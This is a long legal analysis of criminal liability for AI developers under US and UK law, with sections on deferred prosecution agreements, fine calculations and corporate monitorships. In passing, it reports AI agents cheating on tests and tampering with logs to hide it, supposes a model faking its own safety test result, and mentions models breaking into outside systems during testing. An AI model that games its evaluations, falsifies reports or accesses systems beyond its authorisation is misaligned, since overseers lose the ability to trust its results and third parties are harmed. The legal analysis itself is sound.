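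Florida courts would apply their own rule for attributing an employee's crime to a company, but prosecutors would first need a guilty employee, meaning someone at OpenAI who wanted the shooting to happen. There is no public evidence of such a person. The chatbot's replies, however encouraging, cannot substitute for an employee's intent. Uthmeier seems to understand this difficulty. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him asking what "intentionality" there was at the company and how aware its executives were.

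Awareness alone would not be enough, as two federal prosecutions discussed by Just Security illustrate. Managers of the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements to hide what the ads were selling and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after several official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. A general-purpose chatbot is much more like FedEx than Backpage, but that would change if a developer advertised its model to people planning attacks or taught them to get around the model's filters.

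Culpable negligence is a more promising charge. In Florida, a killing through culpable negligence is manslaughter, even if the defendant did not want anyone to die. The conduct must go beyond ordinary carelessness and show reckless disregard for human life, and the defendant must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it was likely to cause death or great bodily harm. A lesser offence covers exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence, even if nobody is hurt.

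Prosecutors would need specific evidence. If a reviewer had read the gunman's messages and urged a manager to call the police, and the manager had refused to avoid bad publicity, they would have a serious case. If nobody had seen the conversation, they would have to argue that the whole system for handling threats was recklessly poor. The policies and training materials that Florida demanded could help with either argument.

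OpenAI would reply that the gunman caused the deaths. American courts often ask whether a crime like his was foreseeable, so his choice would not automatically excuse the company. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son shot and killed four students at his school. They had given him access to a gun and failed to act on warnings that included a violent drawing he made on the day of the shooting. But a developer has an enormous number of users to watch rather than one son, and many users who write about violence are writing fiction, asking about the news or venting.

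In Britain, a corporate manslaughter charge faces the problems of duty and causation described earlier. Another possibility is the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers someone who does an act believing that a crime will be committed and that the act will assist it. Belief is easier to prove than a wish for the crime to happen. In the very rare case where a senior manager was convinced that a particular user was about to kill, and kept the chatbot helping him anyway, both the manager and the company might be guilty.

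A conviction of OpenAI as a principal is very unlikely on the facts made public so far, and a conviction for culpable negligence would depend on evidence that prosecutors have not published. The law Uthmeier proposed in September would go further. According to WUWF (2026), a company could be liable if its AI product took part in a crime, whether the company owned, controlled or only distributed the product. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitorship and suspension from doing business in the state. Uthmeier's office did not specify what the company would have to know or intend (The Capitolist, 2026), which is the central issue in the present case. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

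### A false safety report

In the last case, nobody is hurt. A model fails a test of whether it can carry out a serious cyberattack. The head of testing changes "failed" to "passed" in a report to a federal agency so that the company can release the model on time.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government. A false statement is material if it could influence a decision. In a case about a misreported test, the prosecutor would have to prove that the model failed, that the developer's head of testing knew it, and that she told the agency it had passed. Test logs and emails might prove all three, and jurors would not need to understand why the model behaved as it did. It would not matter whether the agency believed her or whether the company had volunteered the report.

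This charge is much easier to prove because one person commits the whole offence by making a false statement. In the other cases, the prosecution has to connect a person's state of mind to something that a model or a stranger did later. Respondeat superior then makes the company guilty, because she was doing her job and meant to help it launch a product. The result would be the same if a junior tester had told the lie. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, admitted a similar offence in 2024 over a report on a crash.

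Related charges cover other kinds of dishonesty. Destroying or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, sometimes even if the investigation has not begun. Using a false test result to get money from customers or investors can be wire fraud. A lie to a state agency usually falls under state law, which may be milder. California's law on the most advanced models, for example, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is civil.

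This is the only case where all three routes could work. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to dishonestly make a false representation in order to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it. Faking a test result so that the company can sell a model would probably qualify. If the head of testing did it, the senior manager rule would make the company guilty. If a junior employee did it to benefit the company, a large developer could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

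Somebody must still know that the statement is false, so a compliance officer who honestly passes on a wrong figure has not lied. AI models could make this problem worse. Painter told senators that the OpenAI agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. If a model faked its own test result and the staff believed it, a false report could reach a regulator without anyone having committed a crime.

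### Concealment is easier to prosecute than unsafe design

Uber's 2016 data breach shows how this can work. Hackers stole information about some 57 million people while the FTC was already investigating Uber's security. Joe Sullivan, the security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, without having to decide whether Uber's security had been good enough. Uber signed a non-prosecution agreement the same year.

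The charge of concealing a felony would not fit an AI intrusion in which no human had committed a felony, but an obstruction charge would. A developer could therefore be convicted for lying about a test that harmed nobody, while one that ran a dangerous test and reported the results honestly might face no criminal charge. This makes some sense, because regulators depend on developers for most of what they know about unreleased models. But it means prosecutors may be able to act on an unsafe design only when someone has lied about it.

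The law also does much less about silence than about lying. A developer generally commits no crime by withholding information it has no duty to disclose, and the existing reporting laws may not even cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important parts of its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal said he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. Neither redacting the report nor restricting audits is a crime in itself. OpenAI's position is riskier now that several states have sent subpoenas and Hawley has opened an inquiry, because destroying or altering relevant records could be obstruction.

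Developers may also be tempted to write less down. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record would help a careful company, but prosecutors could use it to convict a careless one. If the law required developers to keep test records and report serious incidents, they could not legally stay silent. This duty would also help address unsafe design, because a developer would have to disclose the danger or commit an offence that prosecutors already know how to prove.

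### The four cases compared

The table assumes a large developer and the facts described above. For the chatbot case, the American column refers to Florida law.

| Case | What a person must have done and known | US: employee's crime | UK: senior manager's crime | UK: failure to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First break-in during a test | Intentionally accessed someone else's computer, knowing that the access was unauthorised | Conviction unlikely, even if switching off safeguards was reckless | Conviction unlikely | Does not cover hacking |
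| Break-in after a warning | The same, though in the UK knowing that a break-in was virtually certain might be enough | Conviction unlikely unless someone meant the models to reach outsiders | Possible in an extreme case | Does not cover hacking |
| Chatbot's user kills | Intended the killing or, for culpable negligence, recklessly disregarded a danger to life | Very unlikely as a principal; culpable negligence possible if someone ignored a specific warning | Very unlikely; corporate manslaughter is a separate and difficult charge | Does not cover violence |
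| False safety report | Made an important false statement, knowing that it was false | Conviction likely, however junior the employee | Conviction likely if a senior manager lied to gain money for the company | Conviction possible if the lie was fraud meant to benefit the company and its procedures were poor |

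## How deferred prosecution agreements and pleas work

A company facing strong evidence, as in the false safety report example, will usually settle. Prosecutors and the company's lawyers negotiate what it admits, how much it pays, what it must change and whether it is convicted.

### From self-reporting to dismissal

Suppose an AI developer's auditors discover that the head of testing sent a federal agency a false test result, and that the sales team used it to win customers. The company first has to decide whether to tell the Justice Department.

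On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first enforcement policy covering all corporate crime except antitrust offences. It replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and local offices. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes three possible outcomes:

- Prosecutors decline to charge a company that reported the offence voluntarily, cooperated fully and promptly put things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as very severe harm. The company must still give up its profits from the offence and compensate the victims.
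- A company that falls short only because its good-faith report did not count as voluntary, or because of aggravating circumstances, normally gets a non-prosecution agreement (NPA). This lasts less than three years and requires no monitor. The fine is 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.
- In all other cases prosecutors choose the outcome, but they can take no more than 50 per cent off the fine, according to Parker Poe (2026).

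A report is voluntary only if the department did not already know about the offence. Telling a regulator or a state government is generally not enough, so a developer that reports an incident to California under the state's AI law could wrongly assume it has met this requirement. A company that hears of an offence from an internal whistleblower must report it as soon as it reasonably can, and within 120 days. If the Hugging Face intrusion had been a crime by OpenAI, the company would have struggled to make a voluntary report, because Hugging Face told the FBI about the break-in before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

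The developer would then need to cooperate with prosecutors. It would typically hire an outside law firm to interview staff and collect test logs and messages, then give prosecutors the facts, including who did what. It does not have to hand over confidential legal advice. The settlement normally protects only the company, so the head of testing could still go to prison.

Prosecutors then decide what the company deserves. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, part of its manual for prosecutors, lists eleven factors, which fall into four groups:

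- The offence: how serious it was, how far the wrongdoing had spread and whether managers condoned it, and the interests of the victims.
- The company's past: its history of misconduct, and how good its compliance programme was at the time of the offence and is now.
- The company's response: whether it came forward, how well it cooperated, and what it did to repair the damage and discipline those responsible.
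- The alternatives and side effects: whether civil or regulatory action, or prosecuting individuals, would be enough, and how much a prosecution would hurt employees, shareholders and others who did nothing wrong.

The factors have no fixed weights, and one can outweigh all the rest. A large AI developer could argue that hospitals and government agencies rely on its models and would suffer if a conviction damaged the company. Prosecutors could answer that the United States has no specialised AI regulator that could order the same reforms.

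Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the prosecutor files the charge in court with a statement of facts. The company accepts that the statement is true and promises not to contradict it in public. The Justice Department normally publishes the agreement and its reasons for settling. Publication would be valuable in AI cases because most of what the public knows about incidents so far is what developers chose to disclose.

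The company also pays a penalty and agrees to reforms. The developer in the example might have to let testers report directly to the board, keep original test logs where nobody can alter them, and report its progress to prosecutors every year. Some agreements also require a monitor. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) found that settlements reached in 2025 had an average term of about 28 months, down from 33 the year before.

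If the company keeps its promises, the prosecutor asks the court to dismiss the charge at the end of the term, or sometimes sooner. In 2025 the department ended DPAs with ABB, Honeywell and Stericycle months early, saying that the companies had met their obligations. If the company breaks its promises, prosecutors can revive the charge and use the statement of facts as evidence, which makes a conviction very likely. US agreements usually let the department alone decide whether the company has breached the agreement. An accusation of breach doesn't always lead to a conviction. The department accused Boeing of breaching a DPA but eventually settled for an NPA.

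### The four outcomes compared

The main differences between the US outcomes are these:

| | Declination | NPA | DPA | Guilty plea with probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | None | None | Filed, then suspended | Filed and admitted |
| Conviction | No | No | No, if the company complies | Yes |
| Payment | Profits from the offence and compensation | Usually a reduced fine as well | Usually a fine as well | Fine and compensation ordered by the court |
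| Who supervises reform | Usually nobody | Prosecutors | Prosecutors | The court |
| If the company breaks the terms | Prosecutors may reconsider | Prosecutors can file charges | Prosecutors can revive the charge | The court can add conditions, extend probation or sentence the company again |

Guilty pleas are by far the most common outcome. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that negotiates such settlements for companies, found 74 publicly announced federal outcomes in 2025. Eight were DPAs, six were NPAs and four were declinations, which leaves 56 guilty pleas. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025) counted 99 outcomes for 2024: 75 pleas, 14 DPAs, eight NPAs and two declinations. The firm later raised the 2024 total to 104.

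The drop in 2025 is weak evidence of the new administration's policy, because large investigations take years and usually slow down when a government changes. Guilty pleas' share of the total has also been stable, at 73 to 77 per cent in every year from 2022 to 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Criminal Enforcement in the Trump II Administration* (2026). Large firms plead guilty too, as every settlement worth $1 billion or more in those years included a plea.

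### What a court can do with a convicted company

After a plea or a trial, a judge can put the company on probation for up to five years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the federal sentencing guidelines' chapter on companies, recommends probation when it is needed to ensure the company takes steps to prevent further crimes. The judge can order the company to set up a compliance programme, report on its progress and let outside experts inspect its records.

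The judge can also order the company to reduce the risk that the same offence will cause more harm, for example by recalling a dangerous product. An AI developer convicted over a false test report might have to withdraw the model until an independent tester had retested it. Such an order would be of little use if the developer had already published the model's weights, because it could not retrieve other people's copies.

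The case of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, is discouraging because five years of probation under a determined judge did not make the company safe. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation, and its probation, which included a monitor, began in 2017. While on probation, it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its power lines had started. The judge, William Alsup, questioned the company closely about its equipment and pressed it to cut back more trees, but when probation ended in 2022, he wrote that PG&E was still a menace to California. The wildfires might have been even worse without his supervision.

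### The fear of destroying a company

Prosecutors can often get guilty pleas, but they sometimes offer companies something milder, partly because of what happened to Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed amid fraud. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had been wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

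Many lawyers concluded that a criminal charge alone could put a company out of business, and DPAs became much more common in the following years. Later evidence suggests that Andersen was an exception. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) looked at publicly traded companies convicted in federal court between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction.

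This is good evidence that most convictions are survivable. But it may understate the danger, because prosecutors may have given DPAs to the companies that a conviction would have destroyed. Andersen was also unusually fragile. Its business depended on its reputation for honesty, clients were leaving before the trial, and federal rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies.

An AI developer is much less exposed. It doesn't need a licence to train models, and most customers would probably care more about how well a model works than about its maker's criminal record. After a conviction, it could still lose government contracts, and investors might stay away when it needed to raise a lot of money. These side effects deserve careful consideration, but they don't justify assuming that a large developer is too fragile to convict.

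### How much say judges have

In the United States, judges have almost no control over a DPA. The prosecutor needs a court's approval only because federal law requires a trial to begin within a set time, and the agreement has to suspend that deadline.

In 2015 Judge Richard Leon withheld this approval from a DPA with Fokker Services, a Dutch aviation company that had sold aircraft parts to Iran, Sudan and Burma in breach of US sanctions. The company had reported itself and agreed to pay $21 million under the 18-month agreement. Leon thought this far too lenient, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals. A federal appeals court overturned his decision in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016). It held that the Constitution leaves charging decisions to the executive, so a judge may check that a DPA is a genuine attempt to let the company prove its good conduct, but may not reject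 it for being too lenient.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) doesn't go before a judge. When a company pleads guilty, the judge can reject the bargain or, under many plea agreements, impose a different sentence from the one the parties recommended.

British judges are involved much earlier. Under the Crime and Courts Act 2013, the prosecutor must go to a judge in private during negotiations. The judge decides whether a DPA is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Once the terms are final, the judge considers both questions again and, if satisfied, approves the agreement in open court and publishes reasons. A judge, not the prosecutor, also decides whether the company has broken the agreement.

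This makes the bargain more open, though not necessarily tougher. When Sir Brian Leveson approved the Rolls-Royce agreement in 2017, he wrote that he had first wondered when any company would be prosecuted if Rolls-Royce was not. The company's exceptional cooperation helped change his mind.

### Crimes that cannot end in a British DPA

The 2013 Act allows a DPA only for listed offences, nearly all of them economic, including fraud, bribery, false accounting, money laundering and the failure-to-prevent offences. A British developer whose head of testing faked a result to sell a model could therefore negotiate a DPA.

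Hacking and corporate manslaughter are not on the list of offences eligible for deferred prosecution agreements, and Parliament did not add them when it extended the senior manager rule to every offence. If a senior manager deliberately used a model to break into a competitor's network, prosecutors could charge the company or decline to prosecute, but they could not suspend the charge in return for reforms. If charged, the company could plead guilty or go to trial.

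A serious crime prevention order can partly substitute for a DPA. It restricts what a company does for up to five years and can provide for an outside monitor. A court can make one when it convicts a company of a serious crime, including hacking, and the High Court can make one without a conviction if it finds that the company has been involved in serious crime. Courts appear to have used these orders very rarely against ordinary businesses. An order also does not spare the company a prosecution, so it gives a company much less reason to come forward than a DPA does.

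Extending the list would be simple and would make the new rule more useful against AI developers. The argument against it is that a company responsible for someone's death should perhaps not be able to avoid a conviction by paying and promising to improve.

### Working out a fine

Suppose the developer with the false test result has 3,000 employees, and its customers lost $20 million because they relied on the result. The developer pleads guilty to one count of wire fraud. The federal guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, set the fine in four steps.

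The **base fine** is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a figure from a table that depends on the seriousness of the offence. The loss here is $20 million, and the developer gained less.

The table gives a smaller figure. Wire fraud starts at level 7, and ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* notes that a loss above $9.5 million added 20 levels under the old rules. With no other aggravating features, the offense is level 27, for which the 2025 table gives $8.5 million. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) raised the amounts in these tables from 1 November 2026. Criminal Legal News' *U.S. Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) puts the increases at between about 18 and 58 per cent, so the new figure is at most about $13.4 million and the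 base fine is still $20 million.

Every company starts with a culpability score of 5. This one gets 4 more points because it has at least 1,000 employees and a senior person took part in the offense, then loses 2 for cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. Its final score is 7.

A score of 7 sets the minimum and maximum multipliers at 1.4 and 2.8, which the 2026 changes did not alter. Applying them to the base fine gives a range of $28 million to $56 million.

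By statute, the fine for one felony count cannot exceed the greatest of $500,000, twice the gain, or twice the loss. Twice the loss is $40 million, so the fine range narrows to $28 million to $40 million. The developer must also repay the $20 million its customers lost. More counts could raise the maximum.

If the developer had reported the fraud promptly, before any threat of discovery, its score would have dropped by 5 points instead of 2. Its fine range would then have been $16 million to $32 million, even without the extra discounts in the department's policy. The cap would also limit the fine for a company with the highest score to $40 million, although the multipliers would give a range of $40 million to $80 million.

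### Why a fine like this would deter little

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so a company of its size would take in enough to pay the maximum fine in a little over five hours. If it had reported the fraud in good faith but too late, and received the full 75 per cent discount under an NPA, the fine would be $7 million, or less than an hour's revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, but either fine would be very small compared with its spending.

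The expected penalty also depends on the chance of getting caught. If only one fraud in four were detected, the fine and repayment together would cost the developer an average of $15 million per fraud. A manager who expected to gain more than that by releasing a model early would have no financial reason to be honest.

When a company's gain from an offence is larger than the loss, the maximum fine is twice the gain. But prosecutors would have to show how much extra profit a developer made by launching a few weeks early, and judges can ignore the gain if calculating it would prolong the case too much. In the PG&E case, prosecutors first sought up to $562 million based on the company's gains from the offence, but they dropped the attempt during the trial and the fine was $3 million.

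Fines are even less suited to near misses. If a developer were convicted over an intrusion that cost the victim $200,000 and earned the developer nothing, the maximum fine would be $500,000 per count, even if the models had nearly shut down a hospital. The judge can consider the threatened harm but cannot exceed the maximum.

A large developer would probably worry more about the conviction, the risk of prison for managers and the duty to reform than about the fine.

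### When prosecutors should impose reforms

Prosecutors are not experts in running companies, and they arguably order reforms too often. Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017), point out that the duties these reforms impose differ from ordinary law because prosecutors create them for one company after the event, and the company can be punished for breaking them even if it commits no further crime.

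They think it is generally better to set the same duties for every company in advance and fine those that violate them. A company facing a large enough penalty will improve its own controls, and it knows how to do so better than a prosecutor does.

This fails when senior managers personally gain from weak controls. Suppose a chief executive will receive a large bonus if a model is released by December, and suspects that honest testing would delay it. A fine falls mainly on the shareholders, so the chief executive may still prefer not to know the results. Arlen and Kahan accept imposed reforms only in this situation. Regulators can seldom tell in advance which companies have this problem, but prosecutors often find out while investigating the crime.

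They give three signs that reforms are unnecessary:

- A controlling shareholder has both the power and a reason to keep managers in line.
- Senior managers reported the offence before anyone threatened to expose it, and cooperated fully.
- The company has since changed fundamentally, for example because it has a new owner.

The department's current policy partly follows the second of these, since a company that comes forward in time usually avoids imposed reforms altogether.

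The argument is useful for AI developers, but it doesn't address their most worrying motive. A rushed release may benefit all shareholders, including managers who hold shares, while the public bears most of the risk. Managers who rush a release for this reason are serving the company's interests. Arlen and Kahan would instead favor a higher penalty or a rule for all developers, and a common rule would be fairer than reforming only the companies that get caught. But Congress has not passed one, and the cap on fines limits the penalty. Until that changes, there is a reasonable case for imposing reforms on a developer whose managers were loyal to its shareholders.

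If prosecutors impose reforms, Arlen and Kahan want them to target managers' incentives rather than corporate governance in general. One way is to give named people precise duties and hold them accountable for failures. For example, the head of security could be required to certify before each hacking test that the environment is sealed. The other is to move the checking from managers who benefit from weak controls to independent directors or an outside monitor.

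## What a monitor does

A monitor checks that a company keeps its promises and recommends further changes where the company's controls are still weak. Suppose the developer with the false test result signs a three-year DPA that requires it to reform its testing. Prosecutors usually rely on a company's own progress reports, but they can insist on a monitor if they doubt that the developer will report honestly or can judge its own controls.

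### Choosing the monitor

*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the current procedure for choosing monitors in the Justice Department division that handles many of the largest corporate cases. The company proposes three to five candidates and names its first choice, but the department makes the final decision. Each candidate certifies that they have not worked for the company in the past two years and have no financial or personal ties to it. The company promises not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends.

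Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee, which includes an ethics official. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the committee's choice but cannot pick or veto a monitor alone. The deputy attorney general's office must then approve the choice.

Selecting a monitor should take about 60 business days but can take much longer. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* describes delays during the Biden administration, when senior officials rejected some nominees. Sandra Moser, a former head of the department's Fraud Section, called the delays "punitive", because a monitor who starts late will probably still be at the company after the settlement should have ended. A late monitor also misses the period when the company is designing its reforms and advice is most useful.

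Most monitors are lawyers, but accountants or technical and scientific experts may suit some cases better (Morford, 2008, *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*).

### From the work plan to the final certificate

The monitor starts by writing a work plan, which typically covers what they will examine, which sites they will visit and when they will report. They also submit a budget for the whole monitorship. *Building Trust From Day One* (Bloom, 2026), a guide for monitors and companies, recommends asking the company for suggestions on the work plan, since it often knows where its controls are weakest. The monitor still decides what the plan includes.

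The company has to give the monitor the documents they need and let them interview staff. Arguments often begin when the monitor asks about the original offence, because monitors are not supposed to reinvestigate it but need to understand what went wrong. In the example, the monitor would try to find out how one manager could change "failed" to "passed" without anyone noticing, but would not look for more people to blame.

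The monitor then tests whether the new controls work. They might pick 50 safety reports and compare each with the original log, or ask testers what happened the last time a model failed. They make some of these checks without warning so the company cannot prepare.

The company usually sees a draft of the first report, so it can correct mistakes and object to impractical recommendations. The final version goes to the company and the Justice Department. *Additional Guidance on the Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grindler, 2010) offers prosecutors model terms under which a company that finds a recommendation too burdensome or expensive can propose another way to achieve the same aim. For example, if the monitor recommends that two people outside the testing team approve every safety report, the developer might instead suggest software that copies results straight from the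 log into the report. If the company and the monitor cannot agree, both explain their positions to the department, which can count an unreasonable refusal against the company when deciding whether it has kept its promises.

In follow-up reviews, the monitor checks whether the company has made the agreed changes and whether they are working. Under the 2025 policy, the monitor, the company and prosecutors must meet at least twice a year.

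At the end of the monitorship, the monitor usually certifies whether the compliance programme is good enough to prevent and detect similar offences. The company's leaders must personally certify that it is, and can face penalties if they lie. Prosecutors can usually extend the monitorship if the company has not met its obligations, or end it early if a monitor is no longer needed, for example because the company has left the business in which the offence took place.

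### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor's powers come from the settlement or the court's sentence and are normally limited to inspecting, recommending and reporting. The monitor cannot run the company, fire anyone, overrule the board or halt a product. Morford wanted the directors and officers to remain responsible for the company's conduct, partly because the monitor does not answer to shareholders.

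Suppose the monitor learns that the developer is about to run a dangerous hacking test in an environment that is not sealed. The monitor cannot cancel the test, but can warn the managers and, because the public may be at risk, report directly to the Justice Department. Prosecutors could threaten to declare a breach of the agreement, which might persuade the company to wait. But if the test starts in an hour, the threat may come too late. A monitor is therefore much more useful for fixing a bad approval process than for stopping an emergency, unless the settlement gives them unusual powers.

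### Who pays and who sees the reports

The company pays for the monitor, and the cost can be very large. Two subsidiaries of Glencore, a Swiss mining and commodities group, reported $142 million in related costs over 2023 and 2024, according to CryptoRank.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential advice between lawyers and their clients from disclosure, does not cover the monitor's work. Even a monitor who is a lawyer is not the company's lawyer, and part of the job is to report to the government. What employees tell the monitor could therefore reach prosecutors and, in some cases, people suing the company. The company can still protect advice from its own lawyers. In the example, a sensible monitor would interview the testers instead of asking for the law firm's notes of its interviews with them.

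A monitor's reports are not privileged, but the terms of the settlement usually keep them confidential. They can contain trade secrets and describe weaknesses that criminals could exploit, and employees may speak more freely if they do not expect their words to be published. Courts have sometimes accepted these reasons for confidentiality, as when a US appeals court kept a report on the bank HSBC sealed.

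### How US policy developed

The department's rules grew out of a dispute about favouritism. In 2007 five makers of hip and knee implants settled a federal investigation into payments to surgeons who used their products. Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose the monitors. For one company, Zimmer, he chose John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general who had been his boss. Ashcroft's firm stood to earn $28 million to $52 million. Many members of Congress thought this looked like patronage.

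Until March 2008, local prosecutors chose monitors without formal guidance from the department (Mondaq, 2008). Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued his memo that month, shortly before a congressional hearing on the appointments. It introduced the committees and the requirement that the deputy attorney general's office approve monitors, and it barred monitors from working for the company for at least a year afterwards.

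Some companies complained to the GAO (2009), the audit agency of Congress, that they had little power to challenge the amount and scope of a monitor's work. In his memo, Grindler responded by telling prosecutors to explain in each settlement how the department could help resolve disputes.

Later administrations disagreed mainly about how often to use monitors. In the Department of Justice's *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018), officials under President Trump told prosecutors to favour a monitor only where there was a demonstrated need and a clear benefit relative to the cost. Over the previous five years, about one in three corporate settlements had included a monitor, according to JD Supra.

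Many lawyers took the 2018 memo as a presumption against monitors, and the Biden administration withdrew any such presumption in 2021. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Clarifies Monitorship Factors and Monitor Selection Considerations* (2023) describes the policy that followed. Prosecutors were to start with no presumption either way and weigh ten factors, including whether senior managers had ignored the offence and whether the company had tested its new controls. After a monitorship ended, the monitor and their whole team could not work for the company for three years, a longer ban than before.

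Galeotti's memo of May 2025 cut the ban back to two years and the ten factors to four:

- How likely the company is to commit another crime that significantly affects US interests.
- Whether a regulator can supervise the company well enough without a monitor.
- How good its compliance programme and culture are at the time of the settlement.
- Whether its controls are mature, and whether it can test and update them itself.

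The memo also requires every settlement that imposes a monitor to cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor needs the department's approval for the estimated cost of each review, and written permission to exceed it. Costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and to the company's profits, size and risks.

An AI developer could find it harder than a bank to argue that it doesn't need a monitor, because it can't point to regulators that already inspect it, as a bank can. If it had just rebuilt its testing process, it also could not yet show that the process worked. Its best argument would probably be that the offence did not significantly affect US interests, but that would be difficult to argue if the false report concerned a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

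### How many monitorships there are

The Fraud Section, which prosecutes foreign bribery and many other corporate crimes, publishes the names of its monitors. The Department of Justice's *Monitorships* (2025) lists five appointments in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025.

These figures are slightly misleading because they count appointments, not settlements. The monitor appointed in 2025 was for Austal USA, a naval shipbuilder that had pleaded guilty in August 2024. According to the Department of Justice, two agreements with the defence company Raytheon in October 2024 each required a monitor for three years, but its parent company did not yet have one when Willmer and Strohm (2025) reported on the policy in *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*. Tonolli (2026), one of the section's senior officials in 2025, points out in *Takeaways From The DOJ Fraud Section's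 2025 Year In Review* that none of the section's twelve settlements that year imposed a monitor.

The Department of Justice's Fraud Section had 11 active monitorships in 2024 and six a year later, while the number of self-reporting companies stayed at 33. These figures come from the section's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2024* and *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025*. Other parts of the department have monitors too, so the figures are not a national total.

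As of early December 2026, no new Fraud Section monitorships that year were publicly known. In May, Bloom thought it was too early to predict whether there would be any, but expected the number to stay very low under the current administration. Comparisons with earlier years will also become harder because the Justice Department has set up a National Fraud Enforcement Division with its own Corporate Enforcement Section, as described in King & Spalding's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Is Open for Business*.

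### Monitorships that ended early

In early 2025 the department paused some monitorships while it considered whether to end them, and in May it announced a review of every monitorship in the Criminal Division. It has ended several early:

- **Glencore** had two monitors, and prosecutors dismissed both on 19 March 2025, 15 months early, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025). In the Department of Justice's *Government's Notice Concerning Defendant's Monitor* (2025), prosecutors wrote only that they had assessed the facts and were using their "sole discretion".
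- **NatWest and Austal** agreed to stricter reporting on their own compliance in return for losing their monitors, CryptoRank reports. The NatWest monitorship, which followed a guilty plea over fraud in Treasury markets, was due to end later in 2025 anyway.
- **Stericycle**, a medical waste company that had admitted foreign bribery, also left its monitorship early, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*. The department said that Stericycle had met its obligations when it ended the company's DPA.

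Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, may be another case. It had one monitor for the Justice Department and another for the Treasury after admitting money-laundering and sanctions offences in 2023. By September 2025 it was negotiating to drop the Justice Department's monitor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). In April 2026, after reports of $1.7 billion in Iran-linked transfers, Senator Blumenthal wrote to both departments asking what had happened to the monitors (Weiss, *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*, 2026).

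The department did keep the monitors at TD Bank and the military housing company Balfour Beatty Communities, according to Lynch and Prentice (2025), in *US to keep monitors in place for TD Bank, Balfour Beatty*. Tiger Brokers' *Binance Nears Agreement to Exit US Justice Department Compliance Oversight* reports that the department extended the Balfour Beatty monitorship from September 2025 to June 2026 to allow more testing of the company's controls. Balfour Beatty has since left the monitorship.

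Replacing a monitor with stricter reporting is reasonable if the company can now test its own controls honestly. But outsiders cannot judge whether Glencore could do this, because prosecutors gave no reasons and the monitors' reports are not public.

### The main criticisms

Companies complain most about cost. They fear what lawyers call a runaway monitor, who keeps finding new things to examine and charges for all of them. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) notes that some people saw the old arrangement as a "blank check" because companies were wary of complaining and the government was reluctant to interfere. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*, Galeotti also said that monitors can become adversarial and stray from their task.

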